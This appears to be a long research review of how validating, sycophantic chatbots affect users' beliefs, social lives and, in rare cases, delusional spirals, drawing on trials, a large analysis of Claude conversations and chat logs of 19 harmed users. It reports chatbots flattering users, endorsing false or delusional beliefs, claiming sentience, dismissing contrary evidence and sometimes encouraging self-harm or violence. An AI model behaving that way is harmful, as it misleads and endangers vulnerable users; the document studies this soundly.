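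The researchers also had GPT-4o rate the chatbot's opening messages for rapport, which included validating the participant and attending to the feelings behind the belief. The version that only informed people showed far less rapport than the standard one but was about as effective. The version without facts showed as much rapport as the standard one but had only about a third of the effect. Rapport was therefore neither necessary for a large change nor enough to produce one. It might still contribute a few points, because the experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about six or seven points.

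The same methods can strengthen a false belief. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards argued for or against the theory. Confidence in the theory rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for it and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. Standard GPT-4o had similar effects. Participants found the chatbot more collaborative, and no more biased, when it promoted the theory.

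Instructing the chatbot to use only accurate arguments cut the increase in confidence to 4.6 points. This remaining increase resembles a result from Chandra and colleagues' simulations, where selected true facts could still mislead. A chatbot arguing against the theory under the same instruction still lowered confidence by 11 points. When a second chatbot rebutted the false claims, people ended up less convinced of the theory than at the start. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote the theories.

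A chatbot can't rebut a user's theory about her friend's motives as it can a claim about the moon landing, because there is no public record of those motives. It could, however, present the friend's side. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats and Republicans talked for ten minutes with a chatbot that represented the other party, and became less hostile towards that party. The researchers compared this with an equally polite chat about an apolitical topic, to distinguish the effect of hearing the other side from the effect of a pleasant conversation. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) found that hearing disagreement from one's own party or agreement from the other also helps. But while a chatbot can draw on a political party's known positions, it would have to guess what the friend thinks.

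### Does being heard open people's minds?

Carl Rogers expected acceptance to loosen rigid beliefs without any counterargument. *I Am Aware of My Inconsistencies but Can Tolerate Them* (Itzchakov, Kluger and Castro, 2017) reports four laboratory experiments that tested this with human listeners, varying how well someone listened while participants talked about a topic. Empathetic, non-judgmental listening made speakers more aware of contradictions in their own views and made their attitudes less extreme.

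Psychologists call such contradictions objective ambivalence and often calculate it as (P + N)/2 − |P − N|, where P and N are the strengths of a person's positive and negative reactions. If a user's negative reaction to her friend is 5 and her positive reaction is 1, her score is 3 − 4, or −1. If she then remembers the night the friend drove her to hospital and her positive reaction rises to 4, her score rises to 4.5 − 1, or 3.5. She is as hurt as before, but she now has more than one side of the friendship in mind, which is close to the opposite of narrowing.

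Contradictory reactions usually make people feel torn, which gives them a reason to suppress one side. According to Itzchakov, Kluger and Castro, speakers who were listened to well could notice their mixed reactions without being as troubled by them.

*Listening to Understand* (Itzchakov, Weinstein and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea in disagreements, where people have more reason to be defensive. Jewish and Muslim participants in Israel experienced poor, moderate or good listening, in a video scenario in the first experiment and in live conversations in the other three. Good listening made speakers' attitudes less extreme, and most of the effects held even for people who were certain of their attitudes. The researchers define good listening as attention, understanding and goodwill, and note that goodwill doesn't require agreement, which makes it very close to emotional validation without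 endorsement.

The live conversations did not allow a natural back-and-forth, however, so they were unlike most real disagreements. Poor listening may also have made people hold more firmly to their views, which would exaggerate the benefit of good listening. That objection applies less to an earlier study by Itzchakov, Weinstein and colleagues, *Can high quality listening predict lower speakers' prejudiced attitudes?*, which linked good listening to lower prejudice when compared with moderately good listening.

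Being heard may also make people clearer about what they think. In the 2021 KLU talk *Listeners as Persuaders*, Itzchakov listed greater "attitude clarity" and less extreme attitudes among the effects of good listening. Knowing what one thinks is different from being sure that it is right, but a survey question about certainty could easily measure both.

Research on self-affirmation tests a related idea, that people can face unwelcome evidence more easily when they feel secure about themselves. In 2000, Geoffrey Cohen, Joshua Aronson and Claude Steele reported that people who first affirmed a value important to them were less dismissive of evidence against their views on capital punishment. But in 2022, Benjamin Lyons and colleagues brought together political experiments by several research teams and found that self-affirmation had little effect on attitudes, factual beliefs or conspiracy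 beliefs.

Even where self-affirmation worked, the experimenters affirmed something unrelated to the disputed belief and then supplied evidence. A rough equivalent would be a chatbot telling a user "You're a loyal friend" and then asking why her friend cancelled. A chatbot that only affirms the user's theory about her friend is affirming the disputed belief itself and supplying no evidence.

Canvassing experiments are a harder test of non-judgmental conversation because they take place on people's doorsteps. In 2020, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reported three experiments in which 230 canvassers spoke with 6,869 American voters. In the first, arguments alone did not change attitudes towards unauthorized immigrants. Conversations that also included a non-judgmental exchange of personal stories reduced hostile attitudes for at least four months, though only by 0.08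 standard deviations.

The canvassers both listened and told stories. Erik Santoro, with Kalla, Broockman and others, later tried to separate the effects of the two. In results published in 2025, good listening improved people's impressions of the canvasser but did not make the canvasser's story detectably more persuasive.

The canvassing results seem to contradict the conspiracy experiments, in which facts mattered most. One likely reason for the difference is that most conspiracy theories rest on factual claims that evidence can refute, whereas hostility towards a group depends less on any single fact. A quarrel can involve both a factual question, such as whether the friend cancelled out of contempt, and a question that facts alone don't settle, such as whether to forgive her.

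### AI listeners

Experiments with AI listeners have focused on outcomes other than whether people become less extreme, though it would be simple to test this by giving a chatbot the role of Itzchakov's listener. *A Robot That Listens* (2025) examined how much 65 adults disclosed and how engaged they were when they talked with a robot whose words came from GPT-4o. The model was instructed to paraphrase, reflect feelings and show acceptance, but not to ask any questions. Human listeners in Itzchakov's account do ask questions, which may be how speakers come to notice the other side of their own views.

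*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) compared people who shared their emotions with an AI and people who shared them with a human. The AI averaged about 57 words per turn, roughly twice as many as the person sharing, while human listeners averaged about 15. The researchers asked participants how supportive and non-judgmental their partner had been, but the answers don't show whether anyone came to see the upsetting event differently.

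Chatbots can at least cheer people up. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), the chatbot's tone followed participants' mood but was consistently more positive. Conversations generally became more positive over time, but not when people discussed their regrets or their childhood, subjects on which they might most need another interpretation.

### Comfort that leaves the interpretation alone

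Research on how people share emotions with each other gives a reason to doubt that comfort alone will change what they believe. The psychologist Bernard Rimé has found that people talk about most of their emotional experiences and usually feel that it helped, but that talking does not by itself make the memory less upsetting. In a 2012 experiment, he and Frédéric Nils showed people a distressing film, then had them talk to a listener. Listeners who offered only empathy and comfort made people feel closer to others, while those who helped them think about the film differently did more to reduce their distress.

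Feeling less alone is worth something even if one's view of the event stays the same. But someone who feels better after telling a chatbot about her friend may think it helped her understand the situation when it only comforted her.

Repeated sharing can also make things worse. In 2002, the psychologist Amanda Rose introduced the term "co-rumination" for friends repeatedly discussing the same problems, speculating about them and dwelling on bad feelings. Children and adolescents who did this more had closer friendships but also more symptoms of depression and anxiety. A later longitudinal study by Rose and her colleagues found that among girls, co-rumination predicted increases in both closeness and symptoms.

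Co-rumination is hard to classify as either comfort or endorsement. A friend may never say that the user is right, but she helps sustain the user's first interpretation by returning to the cancelled evening and asking what else the friend who cancelled might have meant. A chatbot could do the same by repeatedly asking sympathetic questions about how much it hurt. It will also continue for as long as the user wants, whereas a friend gets tired or changes the subject.

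## What changes over weeks of validating conversations?

Over three weeks, people who talked to a sycophantic chatbot became no more certain of their views than people who talked to a neutral one. But they were slightly less satisfied with their social lives and more inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot. This suggests that validation could distort beliefs more slowly, if people who feel understood by a chatbot stop consulting the friends and relatives who would have corrected them. Researchers have found evidence for the first steps of this process but have not tested the last ones.

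### Three weeks of personal advice

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues report five studies with 3,075 Americans. In the largest study, they randomly assigned 1,364 adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Participants with a chatbot had 12 conversations of at least seven turns each, on personal topics they chose from a list of 16. The researchers based the topics on questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where uncritical agreement could do the most harm.

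All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o with the same instructions about tone. The sycophantic one supported the user's views, the challenging one questioned them, and the neutral one offered several perspectives without taking sides. Because GPT-4o tends to affirm people even without being told to, the researchers had the model edit the neutral replies to remove validating or affirming language. This probably removed some comfort as well as endorsement, so the results reflect both.

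The table compares the sycophantic chatbot with the neutral one, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty after each conversation | (only charted) | No |
| Intellectual humility (recognizing that one's beliefs may be wrong) | +0.01 | No |
| Rating oneself above the average person | +0.06 | No |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 | No |
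| Time spent with other people | −0.03 | No |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | −0.20 | Yes |
| Preference for advice from close people over the chatbot | −0.19 | Yes |

With about 340 people per group, the margin of error for humility was no more than about 0.15 standard deviations, so the trial makes a large change unlikely. Humility can shift in a few weeks, however. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, Mahjabin and Baten (2026) had people work through a structured dialogue about humility with a language model, and the effects were still there two weeks later.

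Participants who used the sycophantic chatbot were more certain of their views than those who used the challenging one, but not more certain than those who used the neutral one. Certainty stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks.

The effects on social life were small. Average satisfaction was 5.51 out of 7 with the sycophantic chatbot and 5.70 with the neutral one. A randomly chosen user of the sycophantic chatbot would be less satisfied than a randomly chosen user of the neutral one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the chatbots had the same effect. Ibrahim and colleagues had listed satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, not a main hypothesis. They tracked satisfaction and advice-seeking during the trial, but people without a chatbot answered only the first and last surveys. Both results therefore compare the chatbots only with each other, and the neutral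 chatbot may have raised satisfaction rather than the sycophantic one lowering it.

Satisfaction may have been lower because the chatbot had turned people against those they had quarrelled with. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this in a further experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who talked to the neutral one.

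This fits the suspicion that the condemning chatbot produced much of the gap in Cheng and colleagues' live chats about quarrels. But the two experiments measured different things, and a person can feel more justified without blaming others more.

In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial, participants chose from a range of topics, and the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations. Three weeks of agreement did not make people more certain in general. But the trial did not follow any single belief, whereas the chatbot in Chandra and colleagues' simulations keeps confirming the same claim. The trial therefore leaves open what happens to someone who asks about the same friend every night and whose chatbot remembers everything she has said.

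### Why the chatbot became more attractive

Three of the smaller studies help explain the shift towards the chatbot. In the first, 228 people rated how much they would want various kinds of support from either an AI or someone close to them. They wanted emotional support and reassurance about their strengths much more from people, but they wanted practical information roughly as much from an AI as from people.

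In the second, 391 people discussed a personal situation with a chatbot. They rated the sycophantic version higher than the neutral one for emotional support (by 0.54 standard deviations) and for reassurance about their strengths (by 0.73), but no higher for information. They also rated it higher for "certainty" (by 0.39), meaning confidence and clarity about what to do next. People can feel this without being surer that their account of events is right. In the three-week trial, people with the sycophantic chatbot were also more inclined to act on its advice, which was more self-focused than the other chatbots'.

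In the third study, 592 people first named a friend, relative or partner whom they would normally ask for advice. After talking to the sycophantic chatbot, they expected to need more effort to make this person understand them (by 0.18 standard deviations) and felt more strongly that they had already discussed the matter enough (by 0.26 standard deviations). A user who has told a chatbot about her cancelled evening might therefore not ring her sister. The study measured only these expectations and feelings, not whether people later talked to the person they had named.

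During the three-week trial, people felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot. Participants who used the neutral chatbot felt more understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, by 0.56 points on average. With the sycophantic chatbot, the gap was 0.13 points. In a statistical analysis, this smaller gap accounted for 41% of the effect on social satisfaction. Feeling understood by the chatbot accounted for 59% of the shift in advice-seeking, finding it helpful for 48%, and feeling good afterwards for 34%. These shares overlap, since they add up to 141%. They are also only suggestive, because the researchers could not randomly assign people to feel understood.

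In the last of the five studies, 500 people had three short exchanges with each version of the chatbot, without labels. When asked which they most wanted to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. People who preferred the challenging chatbot more often said its advice was the most objective.

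Three exchanges capture little more than a first impression, and the initial appeal of friendly chatbots fades. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, participants rated versions that tried to build a relationship 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than versions that avoided one. By the twentieth session, the difference was 4 points.

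### How validation could narrow beliefs indirectly

Suppose a user normally tells four people about a quarrel, and each has a 30% chance of suggesting an explanation she hadn't considered. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. If the chatbot satisfies her need to talk and she tells only one person, the chance falls to 30%. This could happen even if she sees all four as often as before.

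Even a chatbot that comforted her without endorsing anything might leave her feeling that she had talked enough. She might then miss conversations in which someone would have disagreed with her, and her beliefs could narrow over time even if the comfort did them no harm within a conversation.

Ibrahim and colleagues' findings support the early steps of this argument much better than the later ones.

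| Step | What they found |
|---|---|
| She feels understood by the chatbot | Yes, increasingly over three weeks |
| She feels less need to discuss the problem with someone close | Yes, after one conversation |
| She becomes more inclined to ask the chatbot instead of people | Yes, over three weeks |
| She spends less time with people | No detectable effect |
| She discusses fewer of her problems with people | No reported measurement |
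| Those people would have corrected her | No reported measurement |
| She considers fewer explanations as a result | No reported measurement |

The result for time spent with others is evidence against the idea that sycophancy makes people withdraw, at least within three weeks. It is weaker evidence about whether other people correct their beliefs, because that depends on what they talk about when they meet.

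The assumption that other people would correct the user also needs evidence. The Reddit users in Cheng and colleagues' data disapproved far more often than chatbots did, but they were strangers, and a close friend may take the user's side as readily as a chatbot does. A user who would otherwise have talked to such a friend would miss little correction by talking to a chatbot instead.

### Do chatbots replace conversations with people?

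One way to study how weeks of chatbot use affect people is to have them stop. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Those who stopped for 14 days became slightly less lonely than those who stopped for one day, interacted with more people in person, and spent more time socializing. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they resumed using AI.

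This result's apparent conflict with Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that sycophancy did not affect time spent with others may come from what each study compared. Ibrahim and colleagues compared two chatbots, while Zhao and colleagues compared using AI with not using it. Both results would make sense if chatbots replace some human contact whether or not they flatter users. Of Zhao and colleagues' participants, 84% used AI mostly for productivity, and some said they had asked other people during the break for help with tasks they would normally have given to AI. Asking other people may also help correct a user's beliefs, since a colleague who helps with a tense email may explain why its recipient is annoyed. But the reported outcomes were loneliness and social contact, so the experiment does not show whether anyone's beliefs became more accurate. Participants also knew that they were giving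 up AI, which may have influenced what they reported.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. They measured loneliness, socializing, emotional dependence and problematic use, but not beliefs, and they did not vary how much the chatbot agreed with people.

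Loneliness and socializing both fell slightly on average. Every participant used a chatbot, so the season or a holiday could explain these changes. People who talked to the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier and socialized less, but they chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led them to use it more.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* includes a further result from the same trial. At the start and end, participants said whether they would choose an AI, and whether they would choose a human, to discuss personal issues. The share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. (People could choose both.) The shift depended on what they had been talking about:

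| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before → after | Would choose a human, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The researchers assigned the topics at random, so the personal conversations probably caused much of the shift. Validation may have contributed. Participants whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were more likely to choose AI at the end, with the odds about doubling for each additional standard deviation of validation. This is only a correlation, and it could arise because people who confide more give a chatbot more feelings to validate. How often the chatbot asked for personal information did not predict their choice.

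In the same paper's experiments with five-minute conversations, 70.1% of people who had confided in an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had confided in a stranger. The preference can therefore shift in either direction, and a good conversation with a person may lead some users to prefer people again. None of these studies measured whether people became more certain of their interpretation of events, and the preferences were based on what people said they would do, not on whom they later confided in.

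*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested whether a chatbot that remembers its users replaces people faster. It ran for five days with 992 people who wanted to discuss their relationships. One chatbot knew nothing about the user, another had summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third had a profile based on a long questionnaire. People felt closer to all three as the days passed, and personalization made no detectable difference to this.

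After the five days, participants who had used the chatbot without personal information or the one with memory were less comfortable than before asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice. Those whose chatbot had a questionnaire profile did not show this decline. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that this chatbot may have seemed more like a machine and so less like a substitute for a person, but they did not test that explanation. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the decline may have had other causes.

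The reported outcomes do not include how certain people were about the relationships they discussed. The trial also left out the emotional escalation seen in some real chatbots. The model sometimes escalated the emotional content of conversations in a pilot, so the researchers changed its instructions to prevent this.

### A belief that changed only with repetition

Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial measured users' beliefs about AI, but not their beliefs about their own lives. The researchers adjusted Llama 3.1's internal activity to vary how much it sought a relationship with the user. The warmest version joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and confided in the user, while the coldest was formal and distant. They compared the results with those of 1,506 other people who each had only one conversation.

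After a month, people who used the warmer versions rated their belief that AI really is conscious 4.9 points higher on a 100-point scale than people who used the colder ones. After a single conversation, the difference was 0.9 points, which chance could easily explain. Repeated conversations can therefore change a belief that one conversation barely changes. The chatbot also supplied apparent evidence for this belief by talking as if it had feelings, but it could not provide comparable evidence of what a user's friend was thinking.

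Kirk and colleagues' trial also complicates Ibrahim and colleagues' account of why people turn to chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants felt more understood by the chatbot over time, but Kirk and colleagues' participants felt less understood each week, and the decline was faster with warmer versions. Even so, Kirk and colleagues' participants became sadder about ending their conversations. The trials may have differed because they used different models, or because agreeing with someone's reasoning makes them feel understood for longer than friendliness does. In an earlier seven-day experiment, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), the relief people got from each conversation also tended to shrink over the week.

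A month of talking to warmer chatbots had no detectable effect on a combined measure of loneliness and social connection. If such chatbots damage friendships, the damage is either small or takes more than a month to appear.

### What three or four weeks can miss

A three-week trial can detect changes that happen quickly. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, for example, the shift in advice-seeking appeared early and lasted until the end, so it is unclear whether it would grow over a year. The trial could miss slow changes entirely. If certainty rose by 0.01 standard deviations a week, the total after three weeks would be 0.03, far too small for the trial to detect, but after two years it would exceed one standard deviation, a large effect. There is no evidence that certainty rises this way, but a three-week trial cannot rule it out.

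Chatbots would probably also displace correction from other people slowly. A user who stops confiding in her friends will still remember their advice for a while, and they may keep asking how she is. It might take months before they stop, or before she badly needs a second opinion on a problem.

Trials with a few hundred people per group are also too small to reveal much about rare outcomes. If a sycophantic chatbot led one user in a thousand into a delusional spiral, a group of 340 would have only a 29% chance of including at least one such person. Even if none of the 340 had a spiral, the true rate could be almost 1 in 100. The people most at risk may also use chatbots for hours a day, whereas Fang and colleagues' participants averaged about five minutes a day.

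### Surveys of long-term companion users

Surveys can include people who have used a companion app for years. But these people chose to start using the app and to keep using it, so it is hard to tell what effect it has had on them.

Suppose 1,000 people try an app. It makes 200 of them more certain of their views, makes 200 less certain, and has no effect on the other 600. People who enjoy having their views confirmed are more likely to stay, so after a year the app has kept 80% of the first group, 20% of the second and half of the rest. A survey of the remaining users would find 160 people who had become more certain, 40 who had become less certain and 300 who had not changed. The app would appear to make four times as many people more certain as less certain, although its average effect on everyone who tried it was zero. The bias could also run the other way if the most deeply affected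 users did not answer surveys.

*How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how selective such a sample can become. The researchers surveyed 303 current users of Replika and Character.AI, 167 of whom shared their chat histories for a bonus. They then invited the 139 with records from several sessions to talk to a new, generic chatbot once a week, and 110 took part in the first week and 84 were left by the fourth. Those 84 had kept using a companion, agreed to share private conversations and stayed for a month of further chats. The questionnaires covered attachment, dependence and how users saw their companion, but not how certain they were of their beliefs.

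People who choose AI support also judge it more favourably. In the experiments with five-minute conversations, participants rated the AI above a human stranger only if they had wanted an AI, even though its replies were just as empathetic to those who had wanted a human. Asking companion users whether their chatbot understands them or helps them think will therefore overstate how well it would do so for other people. A better study would recruit people before they first used a companion, randomly offer some of them access, and keep surveying those who stopped using it.

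## What do real conversation records show, including cases of delusion?

Chatbot conversations that could severely distort a user's beliefs are rare, making up fewer than 1 in 1,000 in one week of conversations with Claude. Milder problems are much more common when people discuss their relationships. Chat logs from people who became delusional show chatbots repeatedly agreeing with them. But these logs don't show how often this happens to users in general, or whether the same people would have become delusional without a chatbot.

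### A week of Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. A sample this large can pick up rare events that a trial with a few hundred people would miss.

The team looked for three kinds of "situational disempowerment", their term for ways a conversation can leave someone less able to run their own life. The examples here apply all three to the cancelled evening.

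| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The user's picture of reality becomes inaccurate | She becomes convinced that her friend planned the cancellation to humiliate her |
| Inauthentic value judgments | The user's judgments stop reflecting her own values | She values loyalty, but accepts the chatbot's verdict that the friendship isn't worth keeping |
| Actions that don't fit her values | She does something, or lets the chatbot do it for her, that she wouldn't stand behind | She sends a harsh message that the chatbot wrote |

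These categories describe outcomes, not abilities, so the study is not a direct test of reflective autonomy.

To protect privacy, the researchers had language models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe in each category. For beliefs, leaving a mistaken statistic uncorrected counted as mild and validating a questionable belief as moderate. A severe rating meant the chatbot had confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information, so not all severe conversations involved delusions.

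When checked against human ratings, more than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because it accepts a "moderate" where a person would say "severe". Small errors also matter a great deal because severe cases are rare. If Opus wrongly rated just 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the severe cases it reported for beliefs. The screening step, however, missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations.

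### Potential and actual harm

A transcript rarely shows what a user really values or what she does next, so Sharma and colleagues mostly rated the *potential* for harm. They compare this to a doctor's power over a patient, who depends on the doctor for treatment and for an understanding of the illness. That power creates a potential for harm even if the doctor uses it well.

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The other two categories were rarer, but each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000.

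Among the conversations with moderate or severe potential, the researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. They found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of all conversations, and signs that a user had acted against her own values in 0.018%. In the first group, users wrote things like "you've opened my eyes", and some ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Most never expressed regret. In the second group, users had typically sent a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it, writing things like "it wasn't me".

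The team found no actual distortion of value judgments in this sample, but they could detect it only if the user recognized the problem and said so in the same conversation. They consider their figures for actual harm a likely lower bound, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so. But the figures could also be too high. A user who writes "this makes so much sense" may have held the belief before the conversation, and Opus could not check whether an alleged fraud or affair was real.

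### Personal topics carry more risk

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of harm. The rate was about 5% for health and wellness and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. The 8% figure includes moderate ratings and all three kinds of harm, so it is not comparable with the 0.076% figure.

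When Claude risked distorting someone's beliefs, it was usually by endorsing what they already thought and seldom by making things up. The most common subject was what another person was thinking or feeling. Users mostly looked for confirmation and built on it, and rarely tested the belief. In most of these conversations, the potential distortion grew as the exchange went on.

Conversations about value judgments were more stable. Users asked questions like "am I wrong", and Claude gave verdicts on people it had never heard from, calling partners "toxic" or "narcissistic". Some of these labels may have been accurate, but the study measured whether users handed the judgment over to Claude, not whether Claude's judgment was correct.

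Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. In all three categories, conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Conversations in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief also got a higher share than average. The share was well below average only when users showed signs, such as regret, of having acted or judged against their own values.

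These ratings don't prove that users like being misled, because users rated whole conversations and had no alternative replies to compare. An upset user may click thumbs-up because the chatbot comforted her, even if it also endorsed something false.

Training on such clicks could still reward harmful replies. The researchers tested a reward model on 360 prompts they had written to invite harmful replies. They generated up to 32 replies to each prompt and had the model choose among them. Its choices were about as harmful as the average reply, so training on its scores would neither have made the problem much worse nor fixed it.

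The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm rose during 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was newer models, users becoming more open about their troubles, or a change in who left ratings.

### Nineteen people who became delusional

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. GPT-4o accounted for 81% of the messages for which the researchers could identify the model. The researchers found participants through a public survey, a support group called the Human Line Project, and referrals from journalists. They excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions.

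About half of the participants came to believe in pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light, and about half discussed whether the AI was sentient. All participants treated the chatbot as a person at some point.

The researchers read samples of the logs and developed 28 codes for what users and chatbots were doing. Gemini 3 Flash then scored every message for each relevant code. To check its work, three people judged a sample of 20 messages per code. The table shows how often the chatbots did five of the coded behaviors, averaged across participants. It also shows how many of the messages Gemini flagged in the sample were confirmed by at least two of the three people.

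| What the chatbot did | Share of its messages | Flags that people confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmed or encouraged the user's views | 65% | 15 of 18 |
| Gave the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Restated what the user had said | 36% | 3 of 9 |
| Endorsed a delusional belief | 29% | 9 of 12 |
| Claimed or implied that it was sentient | 21% | 13 of 14 |

The rates for affirmation and claims of sentience are fairly reliable, but the rate for grand significance is probably much too high. Users endorsed delusions in 15.5% of their messages, about half as often as the chatbots did. But chatbots tend to write longer messages, which gives them more room to say something delusional.

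The study has no comparison group of users who stayed well, so it can't show that affirmation is unusually common in delusional conversations. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their codes are not unique to delusion. If chatbots affirm nearly everyone this often, affirmation alone cannot explain why these 19 people became delusional and others didn't.

The code for affirmation also combines encouragement with endorsement. The researchers coded comfort separately only when a user was in crisis. Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbot acknowledged their feelings in 66% of these cases and discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56%, but it encouraged or enabled self-harm in about 10%. Users expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages. The chatbot validated their feelings in 60% of these cases and discouraged violence in only 17%. It encouraged violence in 33%,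 according to the paper's chart, though another passage gives 17%. These rates are rough because they come from few messages, and people confirmed only 3 of the 10 messages that Gemini had flagged for enabling self-harm and 3 of the 10 for enabling violence. But they show that a chatbot can respond kindly to a person's despair or rage and still fail to discourage self-harm or violence.

### How a feedback loop could form

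Psychiatrists and AI researchers have proposed an explanation for such cases in *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026). They argue that the danger comes from the way chatbots and users interact, and that neither would produce it alone. *Folie à deux* is a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other.

The chatbot tends to agree with users and adapts its replies to everything they have written so far. Users, like most people, give extra weight to evidence that fits what they already think. Suppose a user writes that his colleagues went to lunch without him and that it felt deliberate. The chatbot agrees that it sounds deliberate. He grows more suspicious and mentions other slights, which shape the chatbot's next reply, and both sound more certain with each exchange.

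Three things could make this loop stronger in some people:

- **Belief-updating.** People with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence, so each agreement may move them further.
- **Reality-testing.** Someone who has trouble checking a suspicion against the outside world is less likely to notice that the chatbot is only returning it.
- **Isolation.** A lonely person has fewer people to check with and more hours to spend with the chatbot. A socially anxious person may prefer it because it will never reject him.

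Chandra and colleagues' simulations suggest that the loop can arise even without these vulnerabilities, if the user takes the chatbot for an honest source.

Dohnány and colleagues tested the idea by simulating 300 conversations about the missed lunch. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia, and another played a chatbot whose manner ranged from paranoid to inquisitive. The more paranoid either side sounded, the more paranoid the other sounded in its next message. But since a language model played both parts, the result shows only that text can escalate this way. The researchers call many of their own claims speculative and say nobody knows how common such loops are. Two of them do report similar dynamics in patients at the British clinics where they work.

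The philosopher Lucy Osler (2025) makes a related argument in *Hallucinating with AI* that doesn't rely on a loop between two separate minds. She starts from the theory of distributed cognition, which holds that thinking can take place partly in the tools people use. For instance, someone who relies on a notebook to remember things will misremember if the notebook is wrong. A chatbot can play the same role, but it also seems to be a conversation partner, a combination that the University of Exeter's *Generative AI does not just hallucinate at us* calls its "dual function". Unlike a notebook, a chatbot agrees with its user and adds details, so a private suspicion can come to feel like something that two people know.

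On this view, people can hallucinate *with* an AI as well as be misled by its errors. This usefully describes conversations in which both sides contributed to the delusion, but it doesn't show how often such conversations occur or whether the person would have become delusional anyway.

### Who leads, the user or the chatbot?

In the 19 chat logs, the false belief sometimes started with the chatbot and sometimes with the user. One participant came to think they could see into the future after the chatbot explained some physics incorrectly. When another showed the chatbot articles and friends' accounts that contradicted its claims about AI sentience, the chatbot dismissed them. Other participants introduced the ideas themselves. One supplied long texts about AI consciousness, and another asked the chatbot to play a prophet and later identified it with a mystical being from their stories.

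Mehta and colleagues, whose two-way model fitted these logs better than a one-way model, also estimated how strongly each side influenced the other. Their model predicts whether the next message will endorse a delusion:

log-odds of a delusional message = baseline + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

Here z₁ counts the speaker's own earlier delusional messages and z₂ counts the other side's, giving recent messages more weight. The βs measure how strongly each count influences the odds of a new delusional message. The table shows the average factor by which earlier messages multiplied those odds, and how much of their influence faded with each turn.

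| Influence | Average effect on the odds | Fades per turn by |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on itself | × 3.0 | 24% |
| User on herself | × 1.5 | 25% |
| Chatbot on user | × 1.5 | 58% |
| User on chatbot | × 1.3 | 78% |

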